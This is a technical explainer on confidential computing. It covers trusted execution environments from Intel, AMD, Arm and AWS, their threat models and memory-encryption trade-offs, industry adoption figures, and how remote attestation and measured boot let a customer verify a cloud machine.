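# Confidential Computing in Industry: What Trusted Execution Environments Have Achieved for Security and Privacy-Preserving Collaboration

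## What confidential computing protects and how it reached the cloud

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. The processing takes place inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a chip where the hardware shields code and data from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Before sending anything secret, a remote party can check what the TEE is running by requesting a report signed by the chip, a process called remote attestation. Most customers are companies and public bodies that rent machines from a cloud provider such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon and do not want the provider's staff, or anyone who breaks into its systems, to read the data they process there.

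Encryption routinely protects data on disks and network lines, but it doesn't ordinarily protect data while a processor is using it, because a processor cannot do normal arithmetic on encrypted numbers. To search a patient database, the machine has to decrypt the records and put them in memory, where whoever controls the machine can copy them. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a white paper from the field's main industry body, distinguishes data at rest, in transit and in use, and presents the last as the new frontier.

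Homomorphic encryption, a cryptographic alternative, allows some computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. It is far slower than computing in a TEE, and as the Confidential Computing Consortium points out, it gives no assurance by itself that the machine carried out the right operations. Inside a TEE, the processor decrypts the data and works at near normal speed, while the hardware blocks access from outside. Secrecy therefore depends on the engineering of a particular chip and on the company that made it.

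### Parties and layers

Suppose a hospital wants to run a small company's diagnostic program over its X-rays on a rented server. This involves four parties: the user (the hospital), the developer (the small company), the operator (the cloud provider that owns the server) and the chip maker. On an ordinary server, the hospital has to trust the other three. A TEE is meant to remove the need to trust the operator. The hospital must still trust the chip maker, because the chip's signature is meaningless without the chip maker's certificate. It must also trust the developer unless somebody inspects the program, because a TEE shields a program that leaks X-rays just as well as one that does not.

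A server is organized in layers, and each layer can normally read and change everything above it. The processor and its firmware are at the bottom, followed by the BIOS, which starts the machine, and the hypervisor, the operator's software that creates and manages virtual machines. Each virtual machine runs a guest operating system, and the application runs on top of that. A defense at any layer fails if an attacker controls the layer below, so the designers of trusted execution environments built the protection into the processor. The trusted computing base is everything that remains inside the protected boundary and must work correctly for the protection to hold.

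TEEs for servers come in two main sizes. An enclave holds a single application or part of one. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) holds a whole virtual machine with its operating system. They draw the boundary in different places:

| Layer | Who usually controls it | Enclave (Intel SGX) | CVM (AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Developer | Trusted, for the part inside the enclave | Trusted |
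| Guest operating system | User or developer | Excluded | Trusted |
| Hypervisor and management software | Operator | Excluded | Excluded |
| BIOS, host drivers, ordinary attached devices | Operator and its suppliers | Excluded | Excluded |
| Processor and its security firmware | Chip maker | Trusted | Trusted |

### The threat model

AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP, the current version of its protection for virtual machines, assumes that every excluded component is malicious and may be conspiring with the others (AMD, 2020). Linux developers have had to adjust to this, since an operating system traditionally trusts the machine it runs on. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao describe the host as a new and unusually powerful kind of attacker. They add that avoiding dependence on the hypervisor is useful even if the operator has no ill intent, because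 a hypervisor is a large body of code with many bugs.

The guest still relies on the host for all contact with the outside world, including network traffic and disk reads. The host also chooses which firmware and kernel to load at startup. It can give the guest a false time or poor random numbers, and a guest with the wrong date may accept an expired certificate. The hardware doesn't prevent most of this, so the user has to encrypt disks and traffic separately, check the startup software through attestation, and write code that treats all input from the host as untrusted.

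The threat model excludes denial of service. The host can deny a guest processor time or shut it down, and AMD treats the operator's ability to terminate any guest as a requirement, since a cloud could not function without it. A hospital can tolerate this because a stopped program leaks no data, but the omission is more serious when the program is meant to monitor the operator.

The documents disagree about which physical attacks are in scope. The Confidential Computing Consortium excludes long or invasive work on the chip itself, such as probing it under an electron microscope, but includes "basic" physical attacks, such as monitoring the bus, the wires between processor and memory. AMD's narrower model covers memory chips that a thief removes and reads elsewhere, but not attacks on the memory bus while the machine runs. In October 2025, researchers read protected data by placing a circuit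 board between processor and memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigation, on the ground that physical attacks are out of scope. A buyer who had read only the consortium's paper could reasonably have expected more protection. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a security guide from the American research institute, repeats one vendor's even broader claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which no chip maker's threat model supports.

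Confidential computing only partly covers side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or patterns of memory access. AMD offers an optional defense against one family of them and leaves the rest to programmers, who are expected to write sensitive code so that its timing does not depend on the secret.

The Confidential Computing Consortium therefore aims only to make spying by the operator no longer "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that the calculation is different for a nation state. This protection suits a cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to lose, where the likely attacker is a rogue employee or an intruder. Even *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025), a market study that the consortium sponsored, advises buyers to check that a remote provider is reputable and keeps its premises secure. Customers no longer have to trust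 everyone with an administrator's password, but they still have to trust anyone who can physically open the machine.

### From tamper-proof boxes to phones

Early designers took physical attack much more seriously. Secure coprocessors, such as IBM's 4758 card of the late 1990s, put a small computer inside a casing full of sensors and erased its keys if anyone drilled in. Banks used them, and still use their successors, to guard PINs and signing keys. The early coprocessors were too expensive and slow to run a large database.

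The trusted platform module (TPM), which the Trusted Computing Group, an industry alliance, standardized in the early 2000s, is by contrast a cheap chip on the motherboard. It stores keys and records measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the software that starts the machine. The TPM brought attestation to ordinary PCs. But it cannot run a customer's program, and the operating system can still access everything in main memory once the machine is running.

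The TPM and Microsoft's plans for a secure version of Windows set off the quarrel over "trusted computing". Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, renamed it "treacherous computing", and the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson attacked it at length. They objected that it secures a computer against its owner. If a film studio can use the chip to check exactly which software a PC is running, and the owner cannot falsify the result, the studio can refuse to send a film to any player it has not approved. A software company could shut out a competitor's program the same way. Defenders replied that owners could switch the chip off, but that choice means little if the bank and the film shop then refuse to serve them.

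In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called "owner override", which would let an owner who was physically present order the chip to sign a false report. The owner could still use attestation to detect a virus, but outsiders could no longer use it as leverage over the owner. Owner override would make confidential computing impossible, because the owner of a cloud machine is its operator, and the outsider who needs a truthful report is the customer, such as the hospital with the X-rays. Cloud customers pay for the feature that the critics wanted removed. The critics' objection is as strong as ever for personal devices, but much weaker for a company that rents out servers and has chosen to sell truthful reports about them.

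Phones proved the critics right. Arm, whose processor designs run nearly all phones, introduced TrustZone in the early 2000s. It divides the main processor into a normal world and a secure one, so that sensitive code runs at full speed without an extra chip. According to ABI Research's *Confidential Computing Consortium Sets the Scene*, phones used such TEEs for payments and content protection for over a decade before the cloud adopted them. Content protection means guarding a film against the person holding the phone. TrustZone was limited because it had only one secure world, which the phone's maker controlled, so an independent developer could not simply load a program there.

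### From enclaves to whole virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached PC processors in 2015, removed that limitation. An application could create its own enclave, and many enclaves could share a machine. None had to trust the operating system, so the trusted computing base became very small. But developers had to split or redesign their programs, and early versions set aside only about 128 megabytes of protected memory for all enclaves together. Few consumer programs used SGX. The best known use was playback of Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, another case of content protection, which stopped working on newer PCs when Intel dropped SGX from its 11th generation of Core processors. Intel kept SGX on servers and brought it to its mainstream Xeon line in 2021 with far more protected memory. To provide that memory, it gave up part of the earlier defense against physical tampering.

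AMD designed its Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), announced in 2016, for the cloud. SEV encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine with its own key, so customers can move existing software across largely unchanged. The first version left the processor's registers exposed whenever control passed to the hypervisor, which SEV-ES fixed in 2017. Both versions assumed a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", because a hostile one could still corrupt the encrypted memory or replace it with an old copy. SEV-SNP added protection against such attacks by software, and Singh, in *SEV-SNP Overview*, dates its arrival to AMD's 2021 server chips. AMD gave up the small trusted base, because a CVM contains an entire operating system and a flaw anywhere in it can expose the data.

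Amazon Web Services (AWS) took a different approach in 2020 with Nitro Enclaves, which let customers isolate part of a virtual machine they already rent. The enclave has no disk, no network connection and no way to log in. This protects secrets from the customer's own administrators and requires no special Intel or AMD processor features. But Amazon's hypervisor enforces the isolation, and Amazon signs the attestation report. AWS says its staff have no means of access. Customers who accept this are trusting the cloud operator, which the other designs aim to avoid.

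Intel later adopted protection for whole virtual machines with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which selected clouds began offering in 2023. Intel defines the trusted base of a TDX guest as the Intel platform, a small software module that manages the protected machines, and everything inside the guest. In October 2026 the company announced the end of its older SGX line. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported that the coming Diamond Rapids processors will be the last with SGX and that support for existing machines will run into the early 2030s. The French trade outlet LeMagIT, in *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026), took this as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for cloud hosts. That looks right commercially, since the more convenient approach prevailed over the one with the smaller trusted base.

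A CVM on the main processor did not cover graphics processors, where much of the most valuable computing now happens. Nvidia extended the protection to its H100 generation, introduced in 2022.

### The consortium and its definition

By then, the companies selling these designs had formed an industry group. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, announced plans for a Confidential Computing Consortium in August 2019, and its *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) followed in October. The leading founders were Alibaba, Arm, Google Cloud, Huawei, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat, and Amazon was not a founder. Some founders already had products on the market. Alibaba, for example, dated its commercial SGX servers to April 2018 in a statement published with the October announcement. AMD and Nvidia joined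 a year after the founding, as TechRadar's *AMD and Nvidia agree on the need for this vital new technology* reported. Members' dues fund the consortium's work.

The consortium defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment" (TEE). It added the word "attested" in a November 2022 revision. It defines a TEE as an environment that provides "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view or alter the data and cannot alter the code. Confidential computing does not require encryption or a cloud, but designs whose root of trust is purely software do not qualify.

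Academic critics have called the definition imprecise and incomplete, and they have a point. It refers to "a level" of assurance without specifying how much. The Confidential Computing Consortium also lists attestability as an optional feature of a TEE, although its definition of confidential computing requires it. Borderline cases matter commercially. For example, the questionnaire for the consortium's own market study listed AWS Nitro Enclaves among technologies "besides confidential computing".

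### Availability and adoption in late 2026

All the large Western and Chinese clouds now sell confidential computing. Alibaba Cloud, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Volcano Cloud offer Intel's TDX, according to *英特尔 SGX 时代进入倒计时，Diamond Rapids 成最后一代支持的至强处理器*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Google's confidential virtual machines run only on AMD and Intel processors, not on Google's own Axion processor. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that this is why Google chose AMD hosts for the TPU 8tx, the first confidential version of its AI accelerator, which it unveiled in November 2026.

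Microsoft has recently focused on speed. Its *Closing the Azure Confidential VM Performance Gap with Intel® TDX* (2026) describes performance as the question every customer asks. At its Ignite conference, the company demonstrated a protected connection between a TDX machine and Azure's networking and storage hardware at up to 400 gigabits per second (Microsoft, *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX*).

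It is harder to establish how many organizations use any of this. The commonly cited figure is 75%, from a July 2025 survey of 600 IT leaders that the research firm IDC ran and the consortium paid for. The Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* presented it as a sign that the technology had gone mainstream. But according to the breakdown in Bues, only 18% had it in production, while 57% were piloting or testing it. Every respondent worked on systems for confidential or regulated data, and half came from finance, healthcare and government. Production use was 37% in financial services and 8% outside those three sectors. Oddly, 12% of respondents had little or no familiarity with the concept, yet only 6% had no plans to deploy it.

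The complaints in the survey are probably more reliable than the adoption rate, since the sponsor had no reason to want complaints. Of the respondents, 84.5% cited checking attestation reports back to a trusted root as a problem, 78% saw confidential computing as a niche technology with little proof behind it, and only 21% mentioned loss of speed.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the December 2025 Newsletter* (2025) also reports that the advisory firm Gartner named confidential computing a top strategic trend for 2026, but this is a forecast and doesn't measure use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for actual use, reporting that trusted computing is involved in building nearly half of the blocks on the Ethereum blockchain. Two of its authors list an affiliation with Flashbots, a company that builds such infrastructure, though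 the blocks themselves are public.

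## How processors isolate and encrypt a workload

Data inside the chip is unencrypted, so confidential computing protects it through access control. Circuits check each attempt to reach protected memory and block those from unauthorized software. The processor encrypts data before it leaves the chip for the memory modules. Designs from Intel, AMD, Arm and Amazon differ mainly in what maintains the records used for the access checks, and in whether the encryption can detect tampering as well as hide data.

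Suppose the hospital's diagnostic program runs in a rented virtual machine and reads part of an X-ray. The program uses a virtual address, which is meaningful only within that program. The guest operating system's page tables translate it into a guest physical address, a location in the memory that the virtual machine appears to have. A second set of tables, which the hypervisor normally controls, translates the guest physical address into a real location in the machine's memory. Both sets of tables map memory in pages, usually 4 kilobytes each. If the processor's cache already holds a copy of the data, the processor uses that copy. Otherwise the memory controller, also on the chip, fetches a 64-byte cache line from the memory modules.

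A hostile hypervisor that controls the final address translation can attack a guest without decrypting anything. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's design, lists four such attacks. The hypervisor can switch a guest address to a different page, restore an old copy of a page's encrypted contents, make two guest addresses share one page, or write random bytes over a page. Restoring old contents could replace today's X-ray with last week's, and the program would analyze the wrong image without any error. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the old ciphertext still decrypts correctly.

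### SGX: one reserved region for all enclaves

At startup, SGX reserves part of the physical memory, which Intel calls the Enclave Page Cache, for the code and data of every enclave on the machine. A companion table records each page's type, its permissions, the enclave that owns it and the virtual address where it belongs (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023, *Intel TDX Demystified*).

A special instruction starts an enclave at an entry point that the developer fixed in advance. Code outside the enclave cannot jump to an arbitrary instruction inside it, which prevents an attacker from skipping a password check by jumping to the code just after the check. If an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the enclave's registers in protected memory and clears them before the operating system takes over.

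SGX does not trust the operating system, but the operating system's page tables still translate the address when the enclave reads the X-ray. The processor therefore checks the translation against its own records. The page must lie in the reserved region, belong to the running enclave and match the recorded virtual address. If the operating system has swapped two pages, the processor raises a fault. Software outside the enclave that tries to read the region gets only a meaningless fixed value.

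The access checks, rather than encryption, keep enclaves apart. All enclaves share a single memory key, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), an Intel paper that first appeared in 2021. That key protects enclave data only after the data leaves the processor.

### SEV-SNP: a key for each guest and a record for each page

The AMD Secure Processor, a small Arm microcontroller on the same chip as the main cores, generates a separate key for each guest from hardware randomness and loads it directly into the memory controller. Even the most privileged software on the main cores cannot read the Secure Processor's internal state. The controller typically has room for a few hundred keys, which limits how many protected guests can be active at once.

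The guest marks a page as private by setting a bit in its own page tables. When it reads the X-ray from such a page, the hypervisor's tables supply the page's location in physical memory, as on any cloud server. Before completing the read, the processor looks up that location in the Reverse Map Table, which records which guest owns each page, the guest address where it belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it. If everything matches, the memory controller decrypts the data with that guest's key; otherwise, the processor raises a fault. The table has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page in the machine, so it takes up only about 0.4% of memory.

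The hypervisor still has to allocate memory, so it can change entries in the table, but only with an instruction that always clears the "accepted" mark. Suppose it tries to replace the page that holds the X-ray by assigning a different page to the same guest at the same address and pointing its own tables there. At the next read, the owner and the address match but the mark is missing, and the guest receives a fault for an address that it accepted earlier. Asad and colleagues explain that only a change by the hypervisor can produce this fault, so the guest should shut down. If the guest's kernel accepted the page again, the attack would succeed. AMD's hardware guarantee therefore depends on the guest's software never accepting the same address twice.

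The processor also checks the Reverse Map Table when the hypervisor writes to memory, and blocks writes to a guest's private pages. A similar check stops attached devices from reaching those pages, so the hypervisor cannot use a network card to bypass the restriction. Because these protections depend so heavily on the table, attackers have targeted the table itself. The processor does not apply this check to the hypervisor's reads, because they return only ciphertext. Ciphertext turned out to reveal more than AMD had assumed, and current chips offer an optional feature, ciphertext hiding, that withholds it from the hypervisor.

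### TDX: an intermediary signed by Intel

Intel's TDX gives control of private address translation to the TDX module instead of the hypervisor. The module is Intel-signed software that runs in a special processor mode and in a memory range that the hypervisor cannot access. The hypervisor has to call the module to create a protected guest, run it or give it memory. The module maintains secure page tables for the guest's private memory and encrypts those tables with the guest's key, while the hypervisor controls separate tables for memory that the guest chooses to share. The module also records the owner of each page so it never assigns one page to two guests. As on AMD's chips, the guest must accept a page before using it.

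When the guest reads the X-ray, the secure page tables produce a physical address whose upper bits contain a key number. The memory controller uses this number to choose the decryption key. The processor reserves some key numbers for protected guests and the module, and raises an exception if any other software uses one. The controller also keeps an owner bit for each cache line, usually in the spare capacity that server memory has for error correction. A write with a reserved key number sets the bit to 1, and any other write clears it.

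If the hypervisor reads the line under one of its own key numbers, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. If it writes to the line, it destroys the data, whereas AMD's hardware would have blocked the write. The write also clears the owner bit, so the controller marks the line as poisoned at the guest's next read. The module then stops the guest permanently, so the hospital loses a running program but does not receive a false diagnosis.

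Intel calls protection by the owner bit alone logical integrity, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the default. It protects against attacks by software, but someone with physical access to the memory modules can set both the data and the bit to any value. Cryptographic integrity adds a message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that requires a secret key, computed over the encrypted line, its address and its owner bit. The MAC also detects bits that flip inside the memory chips, by accident or because an attacker has repeatedly accessed neighboring cells. A technical paper from Intel (2026) gives the MAC's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others, so a random change has at most about a one in 268 million chance of passing. The MAC takes space from error correction, which makes the server somewhat less reliable.

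### Arm CCA and Nitro Enclaves

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) extends TrustZone from two worlds to four. One of the new worlds holds confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. The other holds a monitor, a small trusted program that controls a table recording which world each memory page belongs to. The monitor can move pages between worlds at runtime, so the operator does not have to fix the amount of protected memory at startup. Because the table does not separate realms from one another, another trusted program manages their page tables and keeps them apart, much as the TDX module does for Intel.

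Nitro Enclaves have no equivalent of these tables. The customer's virtual machine gives up some processor cores and memory, which Amazon's hypervisor assigns to the enclave and blocks the original machine from using. The processor translates the enclave's memory accesses through the hypervisor's page tables, as it does for other virtual machines, and does not check those tables against an independent record.

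### Early SGX: encryption with counters

The first SGX processors had the strongest memory encryption of any of these designs. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes how it worked. The engine divided each 64-byte cache line into four blocks of 16 bytes and encrypted block $j$ as

$$C_j = P_j \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K(\text{address},\, j,\, \text{version})$$

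Here $P_j$ is the plaintext, $C_j$ is the ciphertext, $\oplus$ is the bitwise "exclusive or", and AES is a standard cipher with a secret key $K$ that the processor generates at each startup. The version is a 56-bit counter that changes every time the processor writes the line. No combination of address and version repeats, so each write gets a new mask. If the program stores the same diagnosis twice in the same place, the two ciphertexts look unrelated.

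For each line, the engine also stored a 56-bit MAC:

$$T = h(C) \oplus \mathrm{AES}_{K'}(\text{address},\, \text{version})$$

where $h$ is a hash function that depends on a secret key, $K'$ is a separate key, and the engine keeps only the last 56 bits of each term. An attacker who alters the ciphertext can only guess the right value of $T$. One wrong guess locks the memory controller until the machine restarts with new keys. Gueron estimates that a successful forgery would take about two million years on a machine customized for the purpose.

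A MAC alone does not guarantee freshness, meaning that a read returns the most recently written data, because an attacker could record a line with its MAC and version and later restore all three. To prevent this, the engine protected the versions with an integrity tree. It stored eight versions in one line with a MAC that depended on a counter one level up. Eight of those counters were stored the same way, and so on for several levels. The top counters, 4 kilobytes in all, stayed inside the processor, where an attacker could not roll them back. Every write changed a counter at each level, so old data no longer matched the counters above it.

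The tree took up memory and added reads. Of the default 128-megabyte region, 96 megabytes remained for protected data, and *Security, Performance and Energy Trade-offs of Hardware-assisted Memory Protection Mechanisms* (2019) gives the practical limit as 93.5 megabytes. In the worst case, reading one line meant fetching six from memory: the data, its MAC, its version and three levels of counters. A small cache for recently used counters could reduce this to two.

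### Trading freshness for capacity

By the time Intel brought SGX to large servers, customers wanted to put whole applications into enclaves. Johnson and colleagues describe two ways to extend the tree to protect more memory. One is to keep more counters on the chip, which increases the protected memory in proportion to the number of counters. The other is to add a level, which multiplies the protected memory by eight but requires another memory access. Scaling Gueron's layout up to a terabyte of data would require either about 43 megabytes of counters on the chip or five more levels. In both cases, the versions and MACs would fill more than 250 gigabytes of memory.

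Intel dropped the tree along with the versions and MACs. Server SGX uses AES-XTS, a form of encryption that cryptographers originally designed for disks, and so does TDX. AMD uses it on newer chips and a close relative on older ones. It encrypts each 16-byte block as

$$C_j = \mathrm{AES}_{K_1}(P_j \oplus T_j) \oplus T_j, \qquad T_j = \mathrm{AES}_{K_2}(\text{address}) \cdot \alpha^{j}$$

where $T_j$ is now a mask, called a tweak, and $\alpha^j$ is a fixed multiplier for the block's position in the line. The ciphertext depends only on the keys, the address and the plaintext. The processor has no counters to store, fetch or protect, so encryption adds only a small delay to each access and can cover the whole memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, put the increase in encrypted memory at from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

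This weakened secrecy because equal data at the same address now produces equal ciphertext. Intel acknowledges that an attacker who can watch memory traffic over time can build a dictionary for each 16-byte block. For example, if a block holds only the result "tumor" or "no tumor", an observer who learns one patient's true result can recognize the same result for any later patient whose result is written to that address, until the key changes. Programmers can counter this by mixing new random data into every write, which takes extra storage.

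The server designs also gave up protection against physical replay attacks. Old ciphertext restored to its original address decrypts to valid old data. Cryptographic integrity in TDX does not catch this, because the MAC includes no version number and the attacker can restore the old MAC too. Researchers have since exploited both weaknesses with inexpensive circuit boards on the memory bus.

To protect memory against software attacks, the newer designs use access control instead of the tree. SEV-SNP uses the Reverse Map Table, and TDX uses the owner bit. Server SGX marks each line that an enclave has written with a bit in the error-correction memory. If an enclave then reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor disables SGX. Trusted firmware also checks at startup that no two addresses inside the protected region map to the same location. Intel kept counters and replay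 protection on the links between processors. A link needs far less bookkeeping than memory because messages pass over it in sequence, so the processor doesn't have to track a version for every stored line.

| Design | Memory encryption | Old data restored by host software | Data altered by physical access | Old data restored by physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX | AES with counters, MAC and tree | Detected | Detected | Detected |
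| Server SGX | AES-XTS | Blocked or detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| SEV-SNP | AES-XTS or a close relative | Blocked or detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| TDX, logical integrity | AES-XTS | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity | AES-XTS with MAC | Detected | Partly detected | Not detected |

Future chips might avoid the same trade-off. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) proposes a design based on secret sharing, which splits data into pieces that individually reveal nothing. It reports protection against replay with 10% lower performance than AES-XTS. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the encryption engine in current processors.

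### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines compared

An enclave can have a trusted computing base of little more than the processor and a few thousand lines of the developer's own code. A CVM adds a kernel, system libraries and whatever else is in the image to that base, which *NestedSGX* (2024) describes as generally less desirable. AMD's customers also rely on the Secure Processor's firmware, while TDX users rely on the TDX module, the programs that load it, and several SGX enclaves that Intel supplies for attestation. Intel publishes the module's source code, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, customers still have to trust that the version Intel signed matches the code they reviewed.

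AMD processors let a guest recover some of the lost separation by splitting the guest into four privilege levels. A small, carefully reviewed service can run at the highest level, where the guest's own operating system cannot read its secrets. NestedSGX uses the same idea to place enclaves inside a confidential virtual machine. This would reduce the amount of code that can access the most sensitive data, but someone has to split the application again.

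SGX developers must declare every call between the trusted and untrusted parts of a program in a special interface language. Enclave code cannot call the operating system directly, so even to open a file, the program has to leave the enclave and treat the result as untrusted. Tools such as Gramine and Occlum avoid dividing the program by running it unmodified inside the enclave with a substitute operating system, but this enlarges the trusted base again. Most SGX applications also depend on Intel's development kit, so *CCX* (2026), a project to run them on Arm processors, had to reproduce the kit as well as the hardware's behavior.

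A CVM runs existing applications unchanged, but the guest's kernel needs changes so that it can accept pages, handle new kinds of faults and copy data in and out of shared memory for every device. Linux developers have already made these changes, so most customers only have to choose a suitable system image.

Isolation and encryption slow some programs far more than others, so a single figure is of little use. Gueron ran a Go-playing program with ten different inputs in an early SGX enclave and measured slowdowns from 2.2% to 14%, averaging 5.5%. He chose a test that fit entirely into protected memory and rarely left the enclave, to isolate the effect of encryption. Programs that needed more than the 96 megabytes of protected memory had to move encrypted pages in and out, and slowed down far more.

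On SEV-SNP, *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports a mean slowdown of only 0.77% for a program that multiplies matrices by vectors. This is close to the best case, since the program needs few services from the host. In *Query Cost Model Calibration in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), a database query with the same execution plan needed 1.23 times as many instructions under SEV-SNP as in an ordinary virtual machine, but 2.25 times as many processor cycles. Each instruction took longer on average, which the paper attributes to checks of the Reverse Map Table. One query is little evidence about databases in general, but it shows that an arithmetic-heavy benchmark can miss a large slowdown in programs that access scattered memory locations.

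Input and output are the other main source of overhead. A device normally cannot read private memory, so the guest copies data through a shared buffer, and many requests interrupt the guest while the hypervisor handles them. Network-intensive programs have had 21% to 28% overhead in AMD's confidential virtual machines. Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2025) compared SEV-SNP with TDX in *Confidential VMs Explained* and also found effects on startup time and memory management, and inefficient switching between guest and host. Newer processors let some devices access private memory directly after the guest has verified them, which should remove much of the copying.

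### What the operator can still observe

None of these designs hides the pattern of memory accesses. Even the early SGX engine, with its counters and tree, let anyone watching the memory bus see when and where the processor wrote a line. Gueron states that preventing such analysis was not a goal. Hiding the pattern would require oblivious RAM, a much slower technique in which the processor continually shuffles data and makes many dummy accesses.

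The host can learn a good deal about these patterns without a probe. An operating system that manages an enclave's page tables can make a page temporarily unavailable and wait for the fault that shows the enclave has tried to use it. A hypervisor can do much the same to a virtual machine. If the diagnostic program runs one routine for suspicious X-rays and another for healthy ones, the sequence of pages it uses may reveal the result without exposing the image.

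Guests and hosts also share caches and other parts of the processor, and how long one program takes to access a cache line can reveal whether another has used it. On TDX, the hardware that stops the host from using a second address for protected memory can make this spying more precise, down to a single cache line. Intel, like AMD, leaves it to programmers to prevent such leaks by writing code whose memory addresses don't depend on secrets. Cryptographic libraries commonly do this, but few ordinary applications do.

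The hypervisor also schedules the guest and delivers its interrupts, so it can measure how long each piece of work takes. All network and disk traffic passes through the operator's equipment. The guest can encrypt the contents, but the operator still sees the time, size and destination of every message. In the hospital's case, the operator can count the X-rays, estimate their size and tell which ones took the program longest to process.

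## How remote attestation works

A cloud operator could promise to run the hospital's diagnostic program in a protected virtual machine and then run an altered copy on an unprotected one. The hospital could not tell the difference over the network. Remote attestation lets the hospital check both the program and the machine before it sends anything secret.

The check has to come first because the operator's hypervisor can read the virtual machine's initial software while loading it, so the software image must not contain secrets. The X-rays stay encrypted on disk, and the hospital sends the decryption key only after the report has passed the check.

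### From power-on to a signed report

On a server with AMD's SEV-SNP, the Secure Processor starts first and loads firmware that AMD has signed. The firmware derives a signing key from a secret unique to the chip and the firmware's version number, so an update that fixes a flaw also changes the key. The old firmware cannot derive the new key, which prevents an operator still running it from passing it off as the updated version.

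The hypervisor then creates the hospital's virtual machine and copies a small piece of guest firmware into its memory. The Secure Processor adds each page to a running hash. The final hash, called the launch measurement, covers everything in the guest's memory before the guest runs its first instruction. A physical server can rely on a trusted component to load its firmware. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the documentation for an open-source attestation tool, gives the management controller as an example. In a rented virtual machine, the untrusted hypervisor loads the firmware, so the chip has to measure what was loaded.

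The launch measurement often covers only the guest firmware, and a procedure called measured boot covers the rest. Before the firmware starts the bootloader, it hashes the bootloader and adds the hash to a register. The bootloader does the same with the operating system's kernel, and the kernel with the diagnostic program. Each addition follows the rule

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$$

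where $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256 and $\|$ joins two values end to end. The register starts at zero, so after the bootloader $B$, the kernel $K$ and the diagnostic program $D$ it holds

$$R_3 = H(H(H(0 \,\|\, H(B)) \,\|\, H(K)) \,\|\, H(D))$$

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. An altered kernel cannot remove evidence of the change, because the bootloader recorded the kernel's hash before the kernel ran. Returning the register to the approved value would require finding an input that produces it, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. The guest also keeps a log of the components it loaded. If the final value is unfamiliar, the hospital can repeat the calculation from the log and find the component that changed. The log needs no separate protection, because a log with a false entry would not reproduce the register's value.

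Measured boot doesn't stop anything. The altered kernel runs normally, and the only consequence is a different number in the report.

On Intel's TDX, the TDX module keeps these registers. SEV-SNP has no equivalent in hardware, so a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the TPM chip, usually holds them, and the hospital has to ask who controls it. Sardar (2025), a researcher at TU Dresden, asked who owns the secret from which the virtual TPM in Microsoft's Azure cloud derives its identity key, and who signs that key. An operator who controlled the key could report any register values. One remedy is to run the virtual TPM inside the protected guest and include a hash of its public key in the chip's own report.

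When the guest is running, the hospital sends it a nonce, a random value that it has never used before. The guest generates a fresh pair of keys and asks the Secure Processor for a report. Each report has a free field of 64 bytes, which the guest can fill as it likes and the Secure Processor signs along with everything else. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on confidential data, fills it:

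$$\text{report data} = \text{SHA3-512}(\text{public key} \,\|\, \text{nonce})$$

The signed report now links a particular chip, a launch measurement, a public key and the hospital's request.

### Checking the report and releasing the key

The hospital's software makes four checks:

1. **Certificates.** AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the chip's key, which signs the report. The hospital needs only AMD's root certificate in advance and can download the others from AMD. It also checks that AMD has not revoked any of them.
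2. **Firmware version.** The report lists the versions of the chip's firmware, and the hospital rejects any that are older than its minimum.
3. **Nonce.** The hospital recomputes the hash of the public key and its nonce and compares it with the report data. A report that the operator saved last month, before somebody tampered with the machine, contains the wrong nonce.
4. **Measurement and settings.** The launch measurement and the register values must match the ones the hospital expects. The settings matter too, because a guest that permits debugging lets the hypervisor read its memory.

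If all four succeed, the hospital encrypts the decryption key with the guest's public key and sends it to the guest. Anyone who intercepts the message gets only ciphertext, because the matching private key exists only inside the guest.

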